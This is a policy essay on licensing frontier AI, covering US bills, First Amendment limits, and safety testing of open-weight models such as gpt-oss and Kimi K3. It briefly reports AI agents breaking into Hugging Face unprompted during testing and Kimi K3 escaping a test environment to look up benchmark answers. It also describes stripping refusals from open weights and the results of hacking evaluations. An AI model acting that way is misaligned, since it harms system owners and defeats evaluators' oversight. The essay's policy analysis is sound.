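Because of the exemption, a developer that already gives away its weights can launch up to 30 days sooner than a closed competitor that submits to review. A company that earns its money by selling access is unlikely to publish its weights just to avoid a month's delay, because it would lose far more in sales. The exemption is most likely to matter to a company that is undecided about publishing a model's weights, which might value the faster launch more than a government review. Nothing public shows that any developer has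 changed its plans because of the exemption.

The exemption also doesn't guarantee that the government will leave open models alone. The framework's assurance covers models that developers have already released and doesn't address the period before upload. The government's case under export law would also be strongest in that period, because posting weights online sends the technology itself to foreigners. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that export rules exempt widely disseminated software, so the government's case would probably weaken as soon as the weights were public. An "is informed" letter could still stop an American developer from uploading a model, but it would have no effect on a Chinese developer publishing weights from China.

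## The argument for licensing and the bills before Congress

Critics of the Trump administration's interventions in 2026 complained that no statute set out when officials could stop a model or what a developer had to show. A licensing law would specify both. In December 2026, Senator Adam Schiff introduced a licensing bill, the MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Rival bills would give the government less power. Researchers had argued for licensing three years earlier.

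### Five premises

Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues (2023) made the best-known version of the case in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They saw three problems with frontier models. Dangerous abilities can appear without the developer expecting them, safeguards on a released model do not reliably prevent misuse, and abilities spread quickly through theft, imitation and open release. They proposed safety standards, registration and stronger enforcement, which could include a license to deploy a model and perhaps one to develop it. As an argument for a release license, their case needs five premises:

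1. Some frontier models could gravely harm the public.
2. The harm could come before anyone can correct it.
3. Developers have too little incentive to hold a dangerous model back.
4. A regulator can tell which models are dangerous.
5. A government can enforce the license.

If one of these fails, a weaker rule may work better. For example, if officials can usually correct harm in time, a blocking power is enough, and safe models can be released without delay.

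### Grave harm, and how fast it comes

Evidence for grave harm was limited when Anderljung and colleagues wrote. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, reviewed studies of misuse and found that most had not measured marginal risk, meaning the risk that open models add beyond existing technology. Someone who gets a recipe for a pathogen from a chatbot still needs a laboratory, materials and practice.

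Hacking needs none of those, and the incidents of 2026 made the premise much easier to defend. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without being asked to. Nobody died, so the break-in is better evidence that models can carry out attacks on their own than that they can cause a catastrophe. But licensing is meant to prevent the first catastrophe, so it is unfair to expect its supporters to cite one as evidence.

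Opponents of licensing can point to how quickly OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o. But withdrawing a model does little good if a user needs only one afternoon with it to plan an attack, and a developer cannot withdraw open weights that people have already downloaded.

A release license would also have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during testing. A license to train a model, or rules on how a company uses it internally, could cover testing. Either would involve the government much more in a company's daily work than a release license would.

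### Whether developers would hold back anyway

Developers already have reasons to be careful. After a disaster they would lose customers and face lawsuits, and Anthropic limited Mythos 5 to selected partners though no law required it to. Congress could strengthen these incentives without a license by making developers pay for the harm they cause, which would leave the release decision with the people who know the model best. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and make developers liable when a lack of reasonable care causes harm, according to Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025).

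Liability is a weak deterrent when the potential harm exceeds the company's worth. Suppose a company worth $1 billion releases a model that has a 1% chance of helping an attacker cause $100 billion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company can lose only what it has, so its expected loss is $10 million. Taking the risk may therefore make sense for the company. Victims would also have to prove that this particular model had helped the attacker.

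The gap is smaller for the richest developers. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 trillion. It could pay for all but the very worst accidents. The premise is therefore strongest for small companies with capable models, but many proposals exempt these companies to spare them the cost of complying.

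Competition is the other reason to doubt that companies will restrain themselves, since a company that delays a release may lose its market to one that doesn't. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and more than a dozen other groups told Senate leaders in September that voluntary transparency would keep falling short without binding standards, which they said the government should set. Their letter called for mandatory independent audits but not licensing. Someone can agree that companies lack incentives to restrain themselves and still prefer a lighter remedy than licensing.

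### Whether a regulator could recognize a dangerous model

Supporters of licensing often cite the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In 1960 and 1961 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for more evidence that the sedative thalidomide was safe. The drug stayed off the American market while thousands of children in other countries were born with malformed limbs. Kelsey could hold it back because the manufacturer needed approval and had to supply the evidence.

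Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, examined how far that model would carry over. Carpenter is a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA. They define approval regulation as a combination of required experiments and a license that depends on the results, and find several ways in which frontier AI fits it badly:

- A drug is a fixed substance that the agency approves for stated uses. An AI model changes with each update, and its behavior depends on the tools and software around it.
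- Drug trials estimate the odds of known kinds of harm. With AI, nobody has a complete list of the harms, let alone their odds.
- A drug mostly endangers the people who take it, whereas a misused model can hurt people who have never used it.
- Drug production takes place in factories that inspectors can visit. Many people in different places could develop or modify AI models.

Carpenter and Ezell argue that a simple copy of the FDA would fit AI badly, but they do not rule out approval. They also argue that governments could learn from lighter forms of regulation and from better tests.

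Supporters can reply that drug testing was also immature when Congress required it. Companies had to show that new drugs were safe from 1938 and that they were effective from 1962, and those requirements gave them a reason to pay for modern trials. A release license could give AI developers a similar reason to pay for better testing. But the FDA took decades to build its expertise, and AI developers may release several generations of models in the time it takes an agency to hire its staff.

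The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a framework under which CAISI would have to evaluate models before release but could not block them, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. If CAISI had too few staff to test every frontier model in time, some could therefore be released without a completed evaluation. Under a release license, the same shortage would put officials under pressure to approve models they had barely examined.

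Definitions take time as well. The institute points out that four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks, the definition of the incidents companies must report still hadn't been settled. "Unacceptably dangerous" would probably be at least as hard to define.

### Whether a license would hold

A U.S. licensing requirement would apply to American companies and to foreign companies that want to sell to Americans, but it would not stop a developer in China from uploading model weights or Americans from downloading them. Opponents conclude that licensing would mostly delay the companies that comply with it.

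Supporters of licensing reply that few companies can afford to train a frontier model, and that those companies need large data centers that a government can find. Delay also helps, because if a foreign developer publishes an equally capable hacking model six months later, software companies will have had that time to find and patch the flaws it could exploit. Licensing is therefore useful mainly for models that are more capable than any people can already download.

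### Capture and small developers

Economists have long warned that companies can use licensing to their own advantage. Stigler (1971), in *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, argued that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. There is some reason to suspect the same of AI companies. OpenAI publicly supported licensing in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, and employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft were among Anderljung's coauthors. Jeremy Howard, a cofounder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, replied to their paper in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that such rules would concentrate power in the few companies with full access to the best models.

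Anderljung and colleagues recognized the danger of regulatory capture, but since then the leading companies have more often worked to weaken rules than to raise barriers to entry. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, and Anthropic's 2026 draft for Congress is weaker than rival proposals. An agency can favor large companies by approving their models too easily or by refusing other developers' models. Publishing the criteria and the reasons for each decision would help with both problems, as would barring officials from moving straight to companies they had reviewed.

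Licensing would burden small developers more than large ones. The FDA charges over $4 million to review a new drug application that requires clinical data, but it can waive the fee for a small company's first application. An AI agency could also waive its fees, but it could not so easily compensate a small company for the wait for a license, which might use up much of the company's funding. A high compute threshold would exempt most small companies and nearly all downstream developers.

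Delay also affects the public. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, estimated that the FDA's 1962 requirements more than halved the flow of new drugs. Other researchers have attributed part of the decline to other causes. The losses from delay are easy to overlook because nobody can identify the patients a missing drug would have saved.

### Free speech and prior restraint

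In the United States, a license to publish raises a constitutional problem that a license to sell drugs does not. Courts presume that a rule requiring official permission before someone speaks, called a "prior restraint," violates the First Amendment. They are more willing to accept punishment after publication, because a censor can suppress speech by refusing or delaying permission.

Courts have not settled whether the First Amendment protects publishing model weights. The closest cases concern encryption software, which the government once treated as a weapon under export rules. In 1999, a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* that requiring a license to publish encryption source code was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before there was a final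 ruling. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, but said that courts could consider what the code does when deciding how strictly to review a rule.

Programmers also use source code to explain ideas to each other. Nobody can read billions of weights that way, so a court might treat a file of weights more like a machine. But researchers publish weights so that others can study them, and a court might see that as scientific communication. A license for a closed model would be easier to defend to the extent that it regulated running a service, though the developer could argue that the model's answers are speech. No court appears to have ruled on a license to publish weights.

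Even if weights count as speech, a licensing law might survive with the right procedures. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required a film censorship board to decide within a short fixed period, go to court if it wanted to stop a film, and carry the burden of proof. It also required a prompt ruling from the courts. Similar deadlines would make an AI licensing law easier to defend in court. But requiring developers to prove that their models are safe, which is the main attraction of drug-style approval, would conflict with *Freedman*, which puts the burden of proof on the government.

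National security can justify stronger limits on publication. In 1979, a federal judge stopped *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar information, since the order no longer protected any secret. An order blocking one company from releasing its model's weights would likewise become pointless if someone else published an equally capable model.

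### A worked example

The arguments about speed, testing and rival models can go into one formula. The expected benefit of reviewing a model before release is

*p* × *d* × *H* × (1 − *r*) × (1 − *s*)

Here *p* is the chance that the model is dangerous, *d* is the chance that the review catches a dangerous model, and *H* is the harm such a model would do if nobody stopped it. *r* is the share of that harm the developer could avoid by withdrawing the model later, and *s* is the share of the remaining harm that would happen anyway through other models. The benefit of review excludes harm that withdrawal would have prevented or that other models would have caused.

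The figures below are invented. Suppose a closed model and an open-weight model are equally capable and differ only in how much harm the developer can avoid by withdrawing the model.

| | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of danger, *p* | 2% | 2% |
| Chance that review catches it, *d* | 60% | 60% |
| Harm, *H* | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| Avoidable by withdrawal, *r* | 80% | 5% |
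| Would happen anyway, *s* | 50% | 50% |
| **Expected benefit of review** | **$120 million** | **$570 million** |

To estimate the cost of review, suppose that a safe model is worth $100 million a month to the public and that review takes one month. The model has a 98% chance of being safe, so the expected cost of delay is $98 million. Suppose also that the regulator wrongly refuses 5% of safe models and that each wrong refusal costs the public $2 billion. That adds 98% × 5% × $2 billion, which is another $98 million. The total expected cost is $196 million, so review is worthwhile for the open-weight model but not for the closed one.

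Different guesses would reverse these results. If the harm were $1 trillion, reviewing the closed model would be worth $1.2 billion, far more than it would cost. If the chance of danger were only 0.2%, the benefit for the open-weight model would drop to $57 million and review would not be worthwhile. Nobody knows *p* or *H* well enough to rule out either case.

The comparison between the two models is more robust. Review is worth 4.75 times as much for the open-weight model, because 95% of its harm would occur even if the model were withdrawn, compared with 20% for the closed one. That ratio holds for any values of *p*, *d*, *H* and *s* that are the same for both models, but the values may differ. A tester of open weights must also guess what other people will add to the model later, which could lower *d*. Open weights may also bring larger benefits, in which case delaying their release would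 do more harm.

Review can stop being worthwhile if rival models would allow much of the same harm. With the other figures unchanged, this happens when the share of harm that would occur anyway, *s*, reaches about 83% for the open-weight model and about 18% for the closed model. A licensing law could lower *s* because it would cover every American developer. The harm that would still occur anyway would then come mainly from models already public and from foreign developers.

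About four in five refusals would still be mistakes. Out of 1,000 models with these figures, 20 would be dangerous, and the regulator would refuse 12 of them along with 49 of the 980 safe ones. That could be acceptable if a missed danger does 50 times as much harm as a wrong refusal, but the agency would spend much of its time dealing with developers who had a justified complaint.

### Earlier proposals in Congress

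In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing system run by an independent oversight body. According to the Office of Senator Blumenthal, the system would have covered companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To get a license, a developer would have needed programs for managing risks, testing before deployment, governing data and reporting incidents. The proposal therefore focused more on whether a company was fit to develop models than on whether each model was safe to release.

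Congress did not enact it, and in 2025 the two senators tried a different approach with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would have created a testing program at the Department of Energy and barred developers from deploying an advanced system unless they took part, with fines of at least $1 million a day for violations. Developers would not have needed to pass the tests. The department would have used the results to propose a permanent system of oversight to Congress.

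By then the political mood had turned against federal controls. CSIS describes a government worried about overregulation and an emerging consensus that companies should write and publish their own safety frameworks. The hacking incidents of 2026 revived interest in stronger powers. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), Senate negotiators were drafting a bill in September that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

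### Four current bills

The most prominent proposals by early December were the MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act, the FRONTIER Act and a draft that Anthropic had circulated privately. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the first three, which would all create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

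| Bill | Who tests | What can stop a release | Stricter state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Lack of approval | Stay in force |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | An order from the Commerce Secretary | Stay in force |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organizations | A government order | Stay in force |
| Anthropic's draft | Independent evaluators | A court order that the government requests | Some would lose force |

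Only MONITOR would create a release license. Schiff introduced it on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. In September, he had argued for independent monitors inside AI companies, and in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), he wrote that a law should require every company to have them. Hashim and colleagues say that MONITOR would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. A statute would at least give a developer that lost its case something to appeal against, which Anthropic largely lacked when it received its export-control letter in June.

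The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government standards. This answers two objections to a simple release license, because it covers the period before release, when OpenAI's agents escaped, and because evaluators would not have to learn about a model from scratch just before launch. The proposal would also need many skilled officials, whom AI companies could easily hire away.

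SAFE would also regulate more than release. CAISI could limit how fast companies' models gain capabilities, or the resources companies put into developing them, and could require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. The standard arguments about wrong refusals don't address this power, because officials would be judging a company's pace rather than a finished model.

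The FRONTIER Act began as a more modest bill. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, its sponsors took seven weeks to turn the core of a 269-page discussion draft into a bill. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republicans and three Democrats as the bill's original sponsors in July. Representative Lori Trahan released a revised version in November that added self-improving AI as a category of catastrophic risk. Hashim and colleagues find the FRONTIER Act the least prescriptive of the three bills because it contains no binding federal safety standards.

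The license in FRONTIER is for testers, not developers. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), which describes the July version, says that Commerce would license and oversee the organizations that verify developers' work. This could stop companies from seeking out a lenient assessor. Developers would publish a transparency report for each new or substantially modified frontier model, much as under California's SB 53. The maximum fine in that version, though, was $1 million per violation per day, so a 30-day breach could cost $30 million.

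### Anthropic's draft

Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft bill on October 16. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of Politico's report, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) adds that the government would have to convince a court.

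SB 53 uses almost the same figures to define catastrophic risk, but that definition mainly determines what a company must assess and disclose. The figures are much harder to meet as a condition for blocking a model. To act over the Hugging Face hack, the government would have had to show that something far worse was about to happen.

The word "imminent" is a particular problem for weapons because a test can show that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, but not that anyone is about to try. By the time officials have evidence of a plot, an open-weight model may have been public for months.

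Evaluators who found an imminent risk would report it to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. They would register with the department but would not need a license, and the companies could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who hoped for another contract would still have a reason to be lenient.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. That is plausible, given how quickly Commerce shut off Fable in June, although its authority to do so was doubtful. The draft's defenders can cite the same episode as a reason to involve a judge. A court hearing also comes closest of the four approaches to what *Freedman* requires. Keeping the court but dropping the requirement of imminence would preserve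 most of the protection for developers and remove the worst obstacle to acting in time.

### Open weights, liability and timing

The powers that Hashim and colleagues compare would affect open weights differently, though their comparison does not mention open weights. Under MONITOR, the decision comes before release, when refusing permission can still keep the weights private. A blocking power is as effective only if officials have the test results before the developer uploads the weights. Anthropic's draft calls for periodic evaluations of companies and their models, so a developer could publish weights between evaluations unless one were required before each release.

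As Hashim and colleagues describe the draft of SAFE, a developer would have to let officials test its model and meet the government's standards, but could then release it unless the Commerce Secretary stepped in. By that account, critics overstate the bill when they claim it would require permission to publish weights, though MONITOR does require approval.

The claim has some merit, however. If a developer may not upload the weights until the evaluators have finished, and the evaluators have no deadline, officials could withhold permission just by working slowly. The standards could also block some releases. If they require a model to stay safe after someone has removed its refusals, some capable models could never lawfully be released as open weights, even though they might pass if offered as a service. How much SAFE differs from a license in practice will depend on whether the evaluators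 have a deadline and what the standards require.

SAFE would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. This would help plaintiffs like those suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack. The effect on open-weight releases would depend largely on whether developers remained liable after someone else altered their models. If they did, few companies could afford to publish a capable model's weights, and the bill would discourage open release more than any testing rule would.

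None of the public descriptions of SAFE specifies which models count as "frontier." *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes rules that would adapt as the technology changes but gives no compute or revenue threshold. The July version of FRONTIER sorted developers into tiers and gave the heaviest duties, including outside verification, to the "very large" ones, so a small company with a dangerous open-weight model could avoid outside verification.

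Hashim and colleagues identify timing as the main weakness of SAFE. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the bill would take effect 18 months after it became law. If it became law in March 2027, those parts would start in September 2028. A shorter period would also be risky, because the Defense Department needed nearly six years to set up its certification program for contractors, even though that program checked ordinary computer security against an existing list.

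### State laws and prospects

Congress has been divided for longer over whether a federal law should override state laws than over licensing. Senator Ted Cruz has pushed for national rules to avoid what he calls a chaotic patchwork, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Under national rules, a company would face one set of duties instead of 50. But if Congress passed a weak law and barred states from adding to it, companies could end up with fewer duties than they have now.

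MONITOR, SAFE and the revised FRONTIER would all let states pass stricter rules. Jacobs calls SAFE "a floor – not a ceiling." Anthropic's draft would override some state laws, but The Next Web reports that the company called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier criticized a proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation as "too blunt." In November 2026, California released proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in AI companies. A federal override could cancel those proposals before they took effect.

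SAFE is the only one of the three congressional bills with sponsors from both parties. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the original FRONTIER Act, was still talking with Trahan about the revision but had not formally joined it. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. Democrats will control the next Congress, but they would still need President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

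## Open-weight releases: gpt-oss and Kimi K3

While the bills in Congress are pending, American developers can generally post a model's weights without asking the government, and Chinese developers apparently can too. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, it tried to make the model as dangerous as it could and published the results. The Beijing company Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026 with a post that reported no safety tests. Three months later, it removed hacking material from the training of K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro.

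### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Developers had usually tested an open-weight model by asking it harmful questions and counting how often it refused. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) points out that this tests only the released version. Anyone with the weights can remove the refusals and then train the model further in a dangerous field. The OpenAI researchers therefore did both themselves with the larger of the two gpt-oss models.

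They imagined a skilled attacker with specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They trained one version in biology and taught it to use a web browser better. They trained another on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a program to find a hidden piece of text. For both versions, they used OpenAI's training system for its own reasoning models, a system few attackers could match.

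The researchers compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" capability level. In biology, a model counts as High if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The researchers also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. If these could already do most of what the retrained gpt-oss could do, releasing gpt-oss would add little risk.

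### What the tests found

The biology training raised the model's scores substantially, partly because it no longer refused to answer. The model did better than human experts on long written questions about creating biological threats but worse at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's biology tests, by one point. In four further tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528.

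The hacking version's score on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. Neither model could complete any of five simulated network attacks without help. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching published code for flaws, but probably not on a live system, where each failure might raise an alarm.

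Most of the failures came from managing time badly, struggling with tools and giving up on promising approaches, and had little to do with hacking skill. Better software around the model could correct some of these problems, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that the software they used was simple. A test done before release therefore measures what attackers could do with the tools available at the time, but attackers can keep using the weights as the tools improve.

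The researchers did not retrain the rival open-weight models, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. Even so, on most biology tests at least one rival came close to it. Two of those rivals, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking, came out while OpenAI was still testing, which reduced the marginal risk of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues advise developers to consider absolute risk as well, because comparing each new model with existing ones can gradually raise the accepted level of danger.

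### Outside review and the decision

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its method. The reviewers saw an early draft and unpublished details of the training, and had an hour to question the researchers. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including nine of the 12 they had marked as highly urgent. One result was a new test based on laboratory procedures that were not available online, so the model could not have memorized the answers.

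OpenAI declined the other three urgent recommendations. The first was to give the model several attempts in every test and keep the best, which might have raised its scores. OpenAI had tried this in some tests and expected little further gain. The second was to stop using a test of laboratory procedures that reflected real work imperfectly. The third was to add a comparison that adjusted for closed models' refusals.

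An internal safety group then concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High in biology or hacking, and OpenAI released the weights on August 5, 2025. OpenAI set the danger level, designed the test, ran most of it and made the final decision. The reviewers checked the method but had no vote on the release. Still, the company published enough for outsiders to criticize its reasoning, though no law required it to at the time.

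### Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on July 16, 2026. It is about 24 times the size of the larger gpt-oss model. At first it was available only through Moonshot's apps and API, and the company promised to publish the weights by July 27. The launch post, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), reports scores for coding, office work and understanding images, but none for dangerous capabilities. It warns of "excessive proactiveness," meaning that K3 may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf, and says a technical report will give more details.

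The 11 days before the weights were due gave governments time to test the model. On July 23, CAISI and its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one test, models tried to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model for hacking. But K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the leading closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

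The other test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the leading American models step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack once in 10 attempts, while the two best closed models did so six and seven times. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended business networks on its own if someone directed it and gave it a way in. However, the simulation had no defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms.

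K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. They seem to work better in conversation, where *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a rival open model, gives K3 a safety score of 0.975 out of 1 over several exchanges. A model can evidently refuse dangerous requests in a chat and still carry out an attack as an agent.

For the comparison, UK AISI and CAISI tested the American models' maximum capabilities with the developers' safeguards switched off, though ordinary customers get the models with those safeguards on. *CyberDualEval* (2026) recorded both what the models refused and what the providers' filters blocked, and found a very different ranking. On one measure, three open-weight models completed about 59% to 64% of the risky hacking tasks, while five of seven closed models completed none. Of the closed models' 5,614 refusals, 5,586 came from the provider's filters or from a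 switch to another model, protections that people who download weights don't get.

In August, K3 escaped a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The incident resembles OpenAI's Hugging Face break-in, though Constantin does not report that K3 broke into anyone's systems.

### How far open models trail closed ones

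UK AISI estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. In its tests between January and September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which reports these figures, notes that the evidence on long attacks comes from only a few simulated networks. UK AISI warned that open models' growing abilities created "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse," according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

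The lag may be shorter in ordinary programming. Moonshot reports that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents in October, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. One benchmark is weak evidence that models are equal, especially when a developer chose it for a launch. In a 2024 estimate that Özcan and colleagues cite, the research group Epoch AI put the lag at five to 22 months, depending on the task. Both newer estimates are well below the upper end of that range.

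At advertised rates, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore make about 70 attempts with the DeepSeek model for each one with Opus, which would offset some difference in skill.

The lag of four to seven months is also roughly the time defenders would gain from a review of closed models before release. A license for American open-weight models would extend that time only if foreign developers were slower to catch up.

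### Removing dangerous material from training

Users can switch off an open-weight model's safety filters, so its developer has good reason to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call this one of the most durable defenses. Studies they cite found that models trained on filtered data resisted later harmful training far better than models whose developers tried to remove the knowledge afterward. The filtering did not reduce performance on unrelated tasks.

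Even if filtering keeps a model from learning a dangerous procedure, the model may still be able to follow one that a user gives it or that it finds online. Researchers also don't know exactly which training material produces which ability.

OpenAI's results with gpt-oss were less encouraging than those studies. The company had filtered hazardous material from the training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced. They expected o4-mini to do better at biology, but the two scored about the same. This does not refute the studies of filtering, because halving a dataset is much milder than removing every dangerous document, but it shows that a developer cannot assume filtering worked without testing the finished model.

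Moonshot tried to limit K3.1 Pro's hacking ability by removing cyber-related data from both the training text and the practice tasks, according to *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026). The company also trained a similar version with that data included and tested both on finding and exploiting software flaws.

| Model | Score on Moonshot's hacking test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
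| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model was still far better at hacking than K3 and kept about five-sixths of the uncut version's improvement. Training a model to program better probably also makes it better at hacking, because both require understanding how code works and fails. Biology may be easier to filter, since a developer can leave out much of the literature on dangerous viruses without making the model worse at writing software.

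Moonshot said it aimed not to extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with open weights. By its own scores, the full version would have beaten DeepSeek's open model, but the released version did not because of the cuts. This standard is again based on marginal risk, and it depends on what DeepSeek has already published. Reflection, another open-weight developer, reasoned similarly in November. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates the hacking risk of Reflection's Beam model as "Limited" because its abilities were consistent with those of comparable open models.

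Moonshot's scores do not show how long the effect will last. K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more training, so the cuts probably could not remove what K3 had already learned. An attacker with enough money might also restore some of the lost skill by training the model further, as OpenAI's researchers did with gpt-oss. The weights became public on November 4, so outside researchers can now test this.

### The dispute of July 2026

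K3 also worried US officials because it came from China. On launch day, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) described America's lead in advanced AI as shrinking by the month. Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to improve K3 and of having access to advanced Nvidia chips covered by US export controls.

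The Decoder took the hacking results as support for the charge of distillation, since K3 did much worse at hacking than its other scores might suggest. That is weak evidence, because a developer that had put less effort into hacking would get the same pattern. Fable had also been public for only about 18 days before K3's launch, so any copying must have come late in K3's development, which limits what Moonshot could have copied.

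If the accusations are true, they suggest a way to control models without licensing their release. The United States could make it harder for Moonshot to get chips, and American companies could close accounts that appear to be used to copy their models. Either step might delay the next Kimi model, but neither would affect copies of K3.

Some American companies argued for openness that same month. Nvidia announced an Open Secure AI Alliance on July 27, and Thinking Machines Lab, an AI developer, published *A Safe Path to Open Weights* on July 31. Tse and colleagues cite both for the argument that open models help defenders, who can adapt them and run them on their own systems. Nvidia has a commercial interest in openness because it publishes its own models and sells chips to people who run open models.

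The US government had already considered restricting open weights. In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, advised it to monitor the risks and be ready to act, but not to impose restrictions yet. The tests of K3 are the kind of monitoring the agency recommended. But the government still had no established way to act on a bad result, and the review framework it finished in August 2026 excluded open models.

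### The benefits claimed for open weights

Open-weight releases most clearly benefit research. Some studies of a model's internal workings require its weights, which an API does not provide. OpenAI did not train gpt-oss's written reasoning to look acceptable, partly so that outsiders could study whether such reasoning reveals misbehavior. Outside researchers can also check a developer's safety claims, as they now can with K3.1 Pro.

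Open weights also help privacy if the model is small enough for users to run themselves. The smaller gpt-oss model runs on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory, so a clinic could use it without sending patients' records anywhere. The larger one came close to o3 on a test of health conversations and needs a single powerful chip. Moonshot recommends at least 64 such chips for K3. Few clinics could afford that, and most K3 users will send their data to a company's servers, much as they would with a closed model.

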